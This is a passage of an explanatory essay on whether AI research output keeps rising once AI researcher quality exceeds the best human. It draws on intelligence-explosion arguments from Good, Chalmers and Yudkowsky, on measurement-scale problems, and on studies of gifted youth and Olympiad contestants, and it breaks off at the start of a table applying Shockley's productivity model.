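# Returns to AI researcher quality above the human maximum

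## The question and the terms it needs

Some researchers, including those in artificial intelligence (AI), achieve far more than others with the same equipment and time. Companies that build AI systems expect to hand much of AI research over to those systems, which may eventually become better researchers than any human. The open question is how much more they would then produce. Output might keep rising in proportion as a researcher's quality passes the human maximum (the level of the best human in the field), or the gains might shrink or stop.

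Suppose the median researcher at an AI company needs twelve months to halve the cost of training a certain model, and the best researcher, with the same computers, needs three. (The figures are invented.) Now suppose those computers go to a single copy of an AI system that works at human speed and is as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median. It might finish in three weeks, repeating the fourfold gain. Or it might take ten weeks, because the best researcher spent much of the three months waiting for experiments to finish, and the AI system would have to wait just as long.

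"As far above" needs a unit of measurement. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast of AI progress, uses the standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread in a population; about 16 percent of people lie more than one SD above the mean of a normal distribution. Suppose the process that produced today's researchers kept producing new ones without limit, as though on parallel Earths. The AI system's position is the share of those researchers who would fall below it, converted into SDs. A researcher who is the best of a thousand is about 3.1 SDs above the median. An AI system the same distance above that researcher is at about 6.2 SDs, a level that roughly one researcher in three billion would reach. The definition uses parallel Earths because this one has far too few AI researchers to include such a person. The forecast's own milestone, the "superintelligent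 AI researcher", is twice as far above the best human as the AI system considered here.

### What forecasts take from the answer

A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software, with no growth in computing hardware. AI systems improve the methods for building AI, the better methods yield better AI researchers, and each doubling of progress arrives sooner than the last. Since the hardware stays the same, the acceleration has to come from more, faster or better researchers.

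AI Futures Project expects most of the progress to come from better researchers, specifically those with better research taste, which is the skill of choosing problems and experiments and drawing the right conclusions from results. In its model, faster coding helps less and less once the company's computers are busy around the clock, whereas better taste gets more out of every experiment those computers run. Taste alone could sustain an explosion only if AI systems' taste improves fast enough, as they become more capable, to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. At the model's median settings it falls slightly short, and if only taste improves, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the one before. In 38 percent of the simulations, the doublings get shorter instead. Because the median result is so close to the threshold, a modest change in how much a better researcher is assumed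 to add can change whether the model forecasts an explosion.

A forecaster can decline to model this, but the forecast then covers less. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation group METR, does not treat taste and software engineering as separate skills. It therefore covers when AI systems take over AI research but not how fast progress runs afterwards. People in the industry do not claim to know either. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has reprinted a joint statement whose signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. The signatories call it "hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress" and warn that capabilities could outrun human understanding and control.

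### Quality, speed and number

An AI workforce can surpass a human one in three ways, which forecasts usually group together. Speed is how quickly one researcher completes a given piece of work. A digital copy of an existing employee that finishes every task 30 times faster has the same ideas and makes the same mistakes as the employee, but sooner. Number is how many researchers work in parallel. Thirty copies of that employee working at the ordinary pace could watch thirty training runs at once. Quality is how much research progress one researcher makes per unit of time and resources, with speed and number held fixed. Replacing the employee with the company's best researcher, with the same hours and the same chips, would change only quality.

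Making researchers faster or more numerous does not increase progress proportionally. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion to the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) guess that a company whose staff all worked 30 times faster would advance only about 7 times faster, because each person would have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of their own working time. Also having 30 times as many researchers would perhaps triple that rate. The forecast also includes a step that changes only quality. Its "superhuman AI researcher" matches the best human in quality and is 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous than the human staff. Its "superintelligent AI researcher" has the same speed and numbers but exceeds the best human by twice the best-to-median gap. For this step, Kokotajlo and Lifland raise their forecast of the speed-up in AI software progress from 25-fold to 250-fold.

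A thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* shows how easily the three are confused. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three companies with the same total computing power, equal to ten million H100s (a common AI chip) running for a year.

| Company | Working time | Staff | Quality of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | one week | 800 | nobody above the present median |
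| NormalCorp | one year | 4,000 | the usual mix |
| AutomatedCorp | fifty years | 200,000 | everyone near the present best |

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves, and that AutomatedCorp would progress around 20 times faster than NormalCorp. They argue by symmetry that anyone who thinks a laboratory would slow greatly if it lost time, staff and talent should expect it to speed up greatly if it gained them, unless there is some reason why returns would run out at just the level of present-day human researchers. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects little from automation, but it gives no estimate of what quality is worth by itself, because all three inputs change together and AutomatedCorp's staff only reach the human maximum. Greenblatt and Lifland also considered a version in which every researcher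 improves by the distance between the median and the best few, so that the former best becomes "very superhuman". They set it aside, partly because people find it easier to picture abilities inside the human range.

It is also possible that AI systems will never be superhuman in quality. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report largely by researchers at Google DeepMind, lists advantages of digital minds over biological ones, such as reading, writing and thinking faster, remembering more and copying themselves exactly. These advantages all grow with computing power, but a system could have every one of them without having better judgement than a good human scientist. The report also describes the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis from one of its contributors, Alexander Lerchner, that systems that learn mainly from human writing may recombine human concepts superbly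 and yet be unable to form new ones. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science from before Newton in it. They think it highly improbable that such a model would arrive at general relativity without calculus or the concept of universal gravitation to build on. If the barrier is real, an AI system's superiority might come "solely from superhuman speed and memory".

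Even then, AI research could be fast. Millions of fast copies could outdo any human organisation even if none of them were a genius, and Genewein and colleagues take this route to superintelligence seriously. But the lone AI system in the opening case would be a disappointment, because holding it to human speed and a single copy removes most of what sets it apart. Memory is harder to classify. It counts here as quality because a researcher who can recall every published experiment may well choose the next one better, and so make more progress in the same hours on the same machines.

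### The research cycle

Machine learning research is largely experimental. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, by the research institute Epoch AI, researchers described it as a loop of hypothesis, experiments and results, with the results informing the next hypothesis. For example, a team might suspect that a change to a model's architecture would let it learn from less data. The team decides how small a model will do for a first trial, what to compare it with, and which outcome would be worth following up. Someone writes the code, starts the training run, watches it and fixes what breaks. If the new model is slightly better, the team has to decide whether the difference is real, whether it would hold in a model a thousand times larger, and what to try next.

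Implementation is the middle stage of that process, when researchers write the code for an experiment, run it and debug it. They use taste before and after, to choose the idea, design the trial, interpret the result and decide whether to continue. The essay *You can't skip exploration* describes taste as "a learned feel for value of information", which fits because an experiment is worth running only for what it will teach. Suppose that two researchers each run twenty experiments a month on identical machines, with equally good code, and differ only in taste. If one in twenty of the first researcher's ideas works out, and one in five of the second's, the second finds four times as many improvements.

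Inside a large company, many such loops run at once, at several scales. In the typical month that Kokotajlo and Lifland describe, most of the company's computing power goes into one big training run for the next model, and teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to catch bugs. The ideas that survive move up to larger tests until a few enter the big run. An idea that works at one scale may fail at the next. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* pointed out that some new algorithms work at large scale but not at small scale, so a team that relies too much on small trials will discard good ideas.

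Participants in the Epoch AI interviews reported that forming hypotheses takes researchers far less time than implementing them, though both skills are crucial. In 2024, they all expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on coding and debugging, but AI systems now match experts on some research tasks. Automating implementation helps less than its share of the working day suggests. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding becomes about 100 times faster and estimate that overall progress becomes roughly five times faster, because someone must still wait for experiments, interpret them and choose the next ones.

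The division into taste and implementation is coarse. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, a catalogue of the work done in a frontier AI company, lists more than sixty tasks in six categories, and plenty of work draws on both skills. Finding a subtle bug, for example, requires knowing which odd results deserve suspicion. Still, the division separates what more or faster labour can readily supply from what may depend on a better mind.

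### Measures of progress and of computing power

The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with a given AI system's help than with human researchers alone. If a company makes as much software progress in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. AI Futures Project now calls the same quantity "AI R&D uplift". The multiplier excludes progress that comes from using more computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this is about half of current progress, so a large multiplier speeds up overall AI progress by only about half as much. A multiplier of 5 can come from any mix of quality, speed and number of AI researchers, so it measures quality only when speed and number are fixed.

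Experiment compute is the computing power used to run research experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess, from informal polls with few respondents, that researchers at a leading AI company with a tenth of their present compute would still progress at about 40 percent of their present speed. On this guess, cutting compute slows progress, but much less than proportionally. In the opening case, experiment compute is fixed, so the AI system can gain only by using it better.

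Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, measured as the amount that older methods would need for the same result. If a new training method needs a third of the computation, the same chips provide three times the effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for greater spending on chips and 3 for better algorithms, then round down. Only the last factor is software progress, and it is the one that a better AI researcher would raise directly.

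### The main answers

People who have considered the question disagree about what the AI system in the opening case would achieve. Some expect gains to continue above the human maximum much as they do within the human range, so if the best researcher is worth several median ones, a researcher one equal step further up would be worth several of the best. Others expect each step to add something, but less than the step before. A third group thinks that computers, data and the time experiments take would limit what any researcher could achieve, however able. On some problems the gains may end because the best known solution is already optimal, or close to it. More than one of these answers can be right, for different kinds of problem or at different levels above the best human.

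## What it means for output to be proportional to ability

The best-known reason to expect gains to continue above the human maximum comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

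In Good's argument, a machine that outdoes every human designer will, by definition, build something better than people could have built, but perhaps only slightly better. Good did not say how much a given advantage in intelligence improves a designer's work, and the intelligence explosion depends on that.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), restated the argument formally, so that anyone who rejected it would have to say which part was wrong. In his terms, AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Unless a disaster or a decision to stop intervenes, he argued:

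1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

Chalmers based premise 1 on the possibility of emulating a brain in software and on the fact that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. He based premise 2 on the expectation that engineers could soon improve whatever method first produced AI. Premise 3 is Good's argument. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by δ. If it can create a machine at least δ more intelligent than itself, and each later machine can do the same, the sequence eventually reaches AI++. This argument assumes what Chalmers named the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

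Chalmers also stated the thesis in ratios. If one designer has 10 percent more of some capacity than another, it must be able to create systems with at least 10 percent more of that capacity than the other can. Suppose people can build a machine 10 percent more capable than themselves. Under the thesis, that machine can build one 10 percent more capable again, and after 49 generations the latest machine has more than a hundred times the human capacity. Chalmers also described how the thesis could fail, with a 10 percent gain yielding only 5 percent at the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Even compounded forever, those gains would leave the machines only about 21 percent more capable than humans.

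Chalmers thought that diminishing returns of this kind were perhaps the most serious obstacle of their type. He also allowed that intelligence might have an upper limit, or that more intelligent systems might not be better designers. To support the thesis, he suggested that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet it was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

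A journal published 26 responses to Chalmers's argument. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he suspected that his argument depended largely on it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott came close when he objected that a series of ever smaller improvements approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that he had stipulated an improvement of at least δ every time. That is correct, but it leaves open whether machines could keep making improvements of that size.

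Chalmers also gave a parody of Good's argument, prompted by a remark from a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher", better than all existing teachers, would also be better at teaching teachers, so a "teaching explosion" should follow. Chalmers pointed out that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and that the capacity of the pupils' brains may limit the gains. AI designers, unlike teachers, can change the "brain" itself, but the two arguments have the same form, so the form alone cannot establish proportionality.

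The philosopher Thorstad gives the most detailed criticism of the thesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), pointing out that Turing is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics can grant that the thesis held then and deny that it would hold through many rounds of improvement. Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of switching between intelligence and design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but far less able to design a computer. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) quotes a related objection from the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who distinguishes intelligence at a task from the ability to improve that intelligence. These objections rule out the Turing example as evidence for a general law and leave little in Chalmers's argument to suggest that returns hold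 up above the human maximum, but they do not show that returns fall there.

Chalmers's thesis also combines how a researcher's ability affects research progress with how that progress affects the ability of the next AI system, and one relation can be proportional when the other is not. Thorstad's argument that good ideas become harder to find is about how much progress the next improvement requires. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, and cites an estimate that semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. He adds that the pond would be just as depleted for an artificial researcher. That may be true, but a good angler might still catch four times as many fish there as a poor one. Research output could therefore be proportional to ability even if the thesis is false.

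### Returns on cognitive investment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treated the problem as one of investment, asking how much an AI system gets back from using its thinking to improve its own thinking. He illustrated this with k, a number from nuclear physics: the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to in a pile of uranium. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. In the first human-made self-sustaining reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes.

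Yudkowsky described three positions in these terms. If k is well below 1, self-improvement dies out. People who expect this argue that most problems have exponentially many possible solutions to search, so multiplying the effort adds only a little to the result. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann might then achieve only slightly more than one copy. If k is just above 1, AI raises economic growth gradually, because any single system contributes little compared with the world economy. Yudkowsky himself thinks k is far above 1, in which case each improvement soon leads to a larger one and the system far surpasses human abilities.

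Yudkowsky did not think that history offers a single law of returns. Chess programs, for example, need exponentially growing computing power for steady gains in rating, while exponentially growing investment in chip-making has produced exponentially faster chips. For intelligence, he relied mainly on evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this argument is greatly oversimplified. The argument also assumes that the later gain in intelligence was about as large as the earlier one, and nobody has a unit for comparing them.

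His most relevant prediction for researcher quality is that, with a fixed amount of computing power, running more minds would bring the smallest gain, making them larger or faster a bigger one, and designing them better the biggest. His main illustration is that no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output. The human brain has only about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, and he attributes most of the difference in output to how the brain works. The example suggests that more minds cannot always make up for lower quality. But humans have language and chimpanzees do not, so the comparison may reveal little about two researchers who both have it.

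### Ability has no natural unit

"Twice as able" has no clear meaning, unlike "twice as heavy". Chalmers conceded that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He asked only for a measure that agrees reasonably well with intuition.

Rescaling a measure of ability can also make steady progress look like an explosion. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines measuring chess skill, I, from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play, and supposes that programs improve steadily towards 1. If the same skill is measured as 1/(1 − I), a program at 0.9 scores 10, one at 0.99 scores 100 and one at 0.999 scores 1,000. The score goes to infinity as I approaches 1, although the programs play exactly as before. Hutter prefers the original scale, on which a tiny rise near 1 counts as a tiny rise in intelligence.

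For some work, though, the stretched scale is the useful one. Suppose a project requires a long chain of correct judgements, and a researcher gets each one right with probability I. The average number of judgements up to and including the first mistake is then 1/(1 − I), so raising accuracy from 90 to 99 percent increases that average tenfold, from 10 to 100.

The same ambiguity affects the evidence for Thorstad's claim that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance, which includes Elo ratings in chess and Go. A lead of 400 Elo points means expected odds of ten to one, so equal gains in rating multiply the odds by equal factors. A program that gained 120 points from every doubling of computing power would also double its odds against a fixed opponent with each doubling. Its returns would be logarithmic in rating points but proportional in odds.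 Thorstad's argument is stronger when he asks what unit the other side is using. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

The choice of measure can even settle the question in advance. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) defines a machine's intelligence by which ordinals it knows. Ordinals are numbers that mathematicians use to continue counting past infinity. A designer that knows its creation's code, and knows that the creation is truthful about mathematics, would know larger ordinals than its creation does. On those assumptions, no machine can design a more intelligent one by itself. Yudkowsky has a good answer to proofs of this kind, which is that a definition doesn't change what a machine can actually do.

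Human researchers are no easier to measure. Imagine a field of 1,000 people whose ability follows a normal distribution, and count the useful improvements that three of them find in a year. (The counts are invented.)

| Researcher | Rank | SDs above the median | Improvements a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500th | 0 | 4 |
| B | 159th | 1 | 10 |
| C | 23rd | 2 | 14 |

Returns rise if ability is measured by rank. B is 341 places above A and finds six more improvements, or one for every 57 places, while C is 136 places above B and finds four more, or one for every 34 places. Returns fall if ability is measured in standard deviations, because the gap from A to B is the same size as the gap from B to C, but the first adds six improvements and the second adds four. If ability is defined as output, A, B and C have abilities of 4, 10 and 14, and the graph of output against ability is a straight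 line by definition.

Rank can't measure ability above the human maximum, because no rank is higher than first. Standard deviations (SDs) can be extended past that point, which is one reason forecasters use them, but they measure how rare a researcher is. The step from one SD to two need not be as large, in any other sense, as the step from the median to one. Defining ability as output also works at any level, but it makes output proportional to ability by definition, so the proportionality can't be used to predict anything.

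### Three claims about further gains

People who expect gains to continue above the best human may have quite different things in mind:

- **Additive:** each further step of ability adds the same amount of output.
- **Multiplicative:** each step multiplies output by the same factor.
- **Threshold:** some results are wholly out of reach below a certain ability, however much time or help a researcher has.

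Chalmers used δ for a difference in his main argument and for a ratio in the formal version. Thorstad distinguishes growth by a constant difference, as in 1, 2, 3, from growth by a constant ratio, as in 1, 2, 4.

Additive and multiplicative gains are hard to tell apart among human researchers, but they diverge quickly above the human maximum. Suppose the median researcher finds 2 improvements a year and the best finds 8. Someone halfway between them in ability would find 5 if gains are additive and 4 if they are multiplicative, a gap that one lucky year could hide. An AI system as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median would find 14 or 32. Another increase in ability of the same size would raise those figures to 20 and 128. Data on human researchers could therefore fit both claims about equally well, leaving the output of a much better researcher very uncertain.

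Telling these two apart would require an ability scale defined independently of output, perhaps by a test of research judgement. Researchers could then compare many people at evenly spaced scores to see whether output rises by equal amounts or by equal factors. The answer would apply only to that test, since another test could rank everyone identically but space the scores differently.

A threshold does not depend on the scale. The test for one is to give less able researchers more time, attempts or colleagues. If they take ten times as long as the best researcher but reach the same result, it was not beyond their ability. If they still fail with ten times the allowance, and then with a hundred times, a threshold becomes likely but not certain, because a thousand times might have been enough. Counting improvements would miss a threshold. If two of the best researcher's eight improvements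 are ones no median researcher would ever find, then four median researchers can match the best one's total but cannot replace that person.

### Comparing resources instead of abilities

Some measures need no ability scale because they compare the resources two researchers use to reach the same result. If one needs 25 experiments and the other needs 100, the ratio is four. The compute multiplier makes this comparison for experiment compute, and the opening case made it for time, with twelve months for the median researcher and three for the best. Months and experiments have a fixed unit and a true zero, so "four times" has a definite meaning.

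Needing fewer experiments does not always save time. If each experiment takes a day and researchers must run them one after another, a researcher who needs 25 finishes 75 days before one who needs 100. If both can run all their experiments at once, both finish in a day, and the better researcher saves only computing power. The efficiency ratio between two researchers also depends on the problem. One might be four times as efficient as the other on an easy problem and forty times as efficient on a hard one, and there is no finite ratio for a problem the weaker researcher would never solve.

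People can compare an existing AI system with the best human researcher directly, by giving both the same target and the same computers. Forecasters still need an ability scale for systems that nobody has built, because they have to say how far above the best human a system is before they can estimate what it would save.

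## How research output rises with ability among very able people

A test taken in childhood measures ability independently of research output, because the children have not yet done any research. Psychologists and economists have followed high scorers on such tests for decades, so they can check whether output keeps rising with ability near the top of the human range or levels off.

According to the threshold hypothesis, intelligence helps up to a certain level and adds nothing beyond it. Stewart-Williams notes in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis* that proponents most often put this level at an IQ of 120. About one person in eleven scores above that. If the hypothesis holds for research, the best researchers do not owe their lead to greater intelligence, and an AI system would gain little from being more intelligent than they are.

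### Children who sat a university entrance exam

The psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) describes how the study selected participants. Children who scored in the top 3 percent on an ordinary school test could take the SAT, a US university entrance exam, at 12 or 13, four or five years before the usual age. School tests are too easy to separate very able children, whose scores bunch near the maximum, but their SAT scores spread out as widely as those of high-school students. Few of the children had studied algebra, so the exam tested their reasoning more than their schooling.

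The study selected three groups by test score: the top 1 in 100 of the age group (2,188 children, tested in 1972–1974), the top 1 in 200 (778 children, 1976–1979) and the top 1 in 10,000 (501 children, 1980–1983). If ability follows a normal distribution, those cut-offs are about 2.3, 2.6 and 3.7 SDs above the mean. The table shows the doctorates the men had earned by age 33. It leaves out the women because the comparison includes only 24 women from the top group.

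| Group | Mean mathematics score at 13 | Any doctorate | Doctorate in mathematics, engineering, computing or physical science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 537 | 26% | 5.6% |
| Top 1 in 200 | 567 | 31% | 13.1% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 729 | 50% | 28.0% |

About 1 percent of Americans earn a doctorate, counting degrees in law and medicine. The share of men with any doctorate roughly doubled from the lowest ability group to the highest, while the share with a doctorate in the mathematical and physical sciences rose fivefold.

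The last column also gives weak evidence of diminishing returns. The share slightly more than doubled over the first 30 points of mean score and doubled again over the next 162. But the two lower groups came from different years and partly different regions, and either difference could easily affect the share more than 30 points on the exam.

Lubinski and Benbow, working with Jonathan Wai, therefore also compared people within the two lower groups. Everyone was in the top 1 percent, but the top quarter in mathematics had averaged 620 points and the bottom quarter 455. Twenty years later, the top quarter had more scientific doctorates, more patents and more tenured posts at leading universities. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, found the same pattern for publications when they divided more than 2,300 participants by their combined mathematics and verbal scores.

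Two talent searches identified 579 people in the top 1 in 10,000 of ability. Of those found by the Johns Hopkins search, 24 percent had published at least one peer-reviewed paper and 15 percent held a patent. Of those found by the Duke University search, 39 percent had published a paper and 9 percent held a patent. In the general population, about 1 percent of people hold a patent and fewer than 1 percent have published a scientific paper.

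Most of these results count the people who produced something, not how much they produced, so a participant with one patent counts the same as the one who held 43. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) does report a total of 7,572 refereed articles by 1,650 participants, or about 4.6 each, but that average doesn't show how output varied with score. The study is strong evidence against a threshold at an IQ of 120, since everyone in it was far above that level, but it doesn't establish how much more a higher scorer produces.

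### Olympiad contestants who became mathematicians

Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, measured the amount of output directly. They traced all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils, and whose last appearance fell between 1981 and 2000. Contestants solve six problems worth seven points each. The average score was 16 out of 42, with an SD of 11. Agarwal and Gaule then looked up each person's mathematics doctorate, publications and citations up to 2015, and compared contestants from the same country and the same year. Each extra point went with:

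- a rise of 1 percentage point in the chance of a mathematics doctorate
- 2.6 percent more mathematics papers and 4.3 percent more citations
- a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of speaking at the International Congress of Mathematicians, a mark of honour in the field
- a rise of 0.03 percentage points in the chance of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

Agarwal and Gaule fitted a straight line relating score to the logarithm of papers and citations, so each extra point multiplies output by the same factor, as in the multiplicative claim. Their figures, when compounded, imply that a score one standard deviation higher corresponds to about a third more papers and 60 percent more citations. A perfect score, compared with zero, corresponds to about three times the papers and six times the citations.

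Points on the harder problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easier ones. If ability stopped mattering above some threshold, the opposite would be true, because the hard problems separate the strongest contestants from the rest.

These figures partly reflect who becomes a mathematician. Only about 22 percent of contestants earned a mathematics doctorate, so a rise of one percentage point in that share means 4 to 5 percent more mathematicians. Most of the extra papers could come from high scorers entering the field more often, even if they write no more papers each than lower-scoring mathematicians do.

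Comparing only people with mathematics doctorates avoids this problem. Agarwal and Gaule compared 145 gold medallists and 520 silver and bronze medallists with about 89,000 other doctoral graduates. Medallists, especially gold medallists, published more and were cited more than the other graduates, even those from the ten best departments. The gap was much wider for rare honours. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of those departments.

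Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2025), in *Finding Young Einsteins*, extended the work to Olympiads in other sciences. About 1,000 teenagers a year win medals in them, and past medallists have won 10 percent of the most prestigious science prizes. Three in 100 mathematics gold medallists go on to win one, 60 times the rate among MIT graduates. In a 2024 draft with lower estimates, Agarwal and colleagues found that about one in 56 mathematics gold medallists had won a major prize, compared with roughly one in 150 silver medallists.

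A ratio of 60 in prizes does not mean 60 times the output, because prizes go only to the top of the distribution. Suppose achievement follows a normal distribution and a prize requires a place 3 SDs above the mean. A group whose average is half an SD above the mean will then win 4.6 times as many prizes per head as a group whose average is at the mean. The results also vary by subject. In the 2024 draft, mathematics contestants had won 82 percent of the prizes that went to Olympiad contestants, while chemistry contestants had won one prize and biology contestants none. The link may be strongest where research most resembles the contest. Machine learning relies on experiments, so it is less like an Olympiad than pure mathematics is.

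### Why the threshold hypothesis persists

Seventy-nine academic administrators and scientists signed a 2005 letter to the journal *Science* saying there was little evidence that people with the very highest standardised test scores have more successful scientific careers. "Too many other factors are involved", they wrote. People who agree can point to studies of working scientists in which test scores hardly predict success, and to eminent people with unremarkable scores. The psychologist Lewis Terman, who began a famous study of gifted children in the 1920s, tested and rejected Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, who both later won Nobel Prizes. Lubinski and Benbow blame Terman's test, which was mostly verbal, and think a mathematics test would certainly have identified both boys.

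Studies of working scientists have a different weakness, restricted range. Everyone in them has passed a demanding selection, which can hide a real link between ability and output. For example, a laboratory might score applicants out of ten for ability and for persistence, and hire anyone whose total is at least 15. Someone with 6 for ability would need 9 or 10 for persistence, while someone with 10 for ability would need only 5. Among those hired, the ablest would tend to be the least persistent. If both qualities raise output, their effects would partly cancel, and ability could seem not to matter. Kell and Wai (2019) call restricted range a "lurking threat" to finding such links among experts. A test that is too easy can also hide the link, because it gives many people of different ability the same top score.

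Lubinski and Benbow argue that the evidence for a threshold came from studies with faults like these. They say a fair test needs a hard enough exam, a large sample, achievements rare enough to separate the very successful from the successful, and enough years for careers to develop. The precocious youth study meets all four conditions, and the Olympiad study comes close. Restricted range can explain why other researchers found no link, but not the link found in these two studies.

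### Motivation and training

Motivation might explain part of the link between ability and research output. Children who enjoy mathematics practise it, score well and later work hard at it. Agarwal and Gaule say that their measure of talent could reflect innate ability, practice or both.

*Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) compared 380 people from the 1-in-10,000 group with 586 people who had been graduate students in leading US science and engineering departments. By their mid-thirties, the two groups held posts at the 50 best universities at similar rates. But 26.6 percent of the former graduate students held patents, against 19.0 percent of those who had qualified for the 1-in-10,000 group in mathematics. The men among the former graduate students also worked longer hours, 51 a week against 48. The former graduate students had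 already chosen science as a career, and that choice seems to have mattered more than an exceptional score at age 12.

The review *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* covers a study that followed the same graduate students for 25 years. Those who became leaders in their fields worked longer hours than the others. They had already differed from the others in interests, values and personality early in graduate school.

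High scorers may also produce more because their scores gave them access to better teaching. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) tested this explanation in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, using 1,586 people from the top 1 percent. Among people whose highest degree was at the same level, those with higher scores at 13 were still more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Extra years of education are therefore unlikely to account for the whole link.

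Winning a medal could itself help a young mathematician, by raising confidence or impressing a university. Agarwal and Gaule therefore compared contestants who narrowly won a medal with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups have almost the same ability. In *Talent matters* (2018), an early draft of the study, they concluded that the link between scores and later research reflects underlying talent.

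Even so, circumstances make a large difference. Contestants from low-income countries later published 34 percent fewer mathematics papers than contestants from rich countries with the same score. A score 13 points lower, a difference of more than one standard deviation, would predict an equally large reduction.

*The European research elite* (2025) contrasts two explanations of why a few academics publish so much. According to the "sacred spark" theory, scientists differ from the start in ability and motivation. According to the theory of accumulative advantage, early success brings resources, which bring more success. Accumulative advantage would make human careers a misleading guide to researcher quality, because if the ablest people also get the best laboratories, part of their extra output is due to the laboratories.

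*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) tries to estimate each researcher's productivity separately from their funding and research time. The estimates, which rest on researchers' own beliefs about their work, are still highly unequal, so resources alone probably do not explain the gaps in output. Using test scores to measure ability creates a bias in the opposite direction. Luck affects any test score, and a two-hour exam at age 12 is a rough guide to research ability at 40, so the measured link between scores and output is weaker than the link between true ability and output would be.

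### Shockley's model of research output

Neither study comes close to explaining how unequal research output is. One SD of Olympiad score goes with a third more papers, yet some researchers publish many times as much as their colleagues. The physicist William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor and one of the boys Terman rejected, counted the papers that staff at large laboratories had published. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) describes a typical case in which more than a third of the staff published nothing over four years and a very small fraction wrote most of the papers.

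Shockley proposed an explanation in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957). To publish a paper, he argued, a scientist needs several different abilities:

1. thinking of a good problem
2. working on it
3. recognising a worthwhile result
4. deciding when to stop and write it up
5. writing adequately
6. profiting from criticism
7. having the determination to submit the paper
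8. persisting with any changes the journal asks for.

If F₁ to F₈ are a scientist's levels of these abilities, output is their product:

output = F₁ × F₂ × F₃ × F₄ × F₅ × F₆ × F₇ × F₈

The eight factors multiply because failing at any one wastes the work done on the others. For example, a brilliant result that nobody writes up produces no paper. Someone who is 50 percent better than a colleague at all eight has 1.5⁸ times the output, or about 25 times. If the factors added up instead, the same person would produce only 50 percent more.

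The model also predicts that output will be roughly lognormal, with a heavy tail, even if people differ only moderately in each ability. This is because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution. Shockley found that his laboratory data fitted this shape quite well. The fit does not prove the model right, because accumulative advantage also multiplies output, one success at a time, and can produce much the same shape.

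Shockley's formula implies that improving one ability affects research output differently from improving all of them, which is important for AI. The table applies the formula to AI systems that differ from the best human researcher in various ways.

| AI system compared with the best human | Output compared with the best human |
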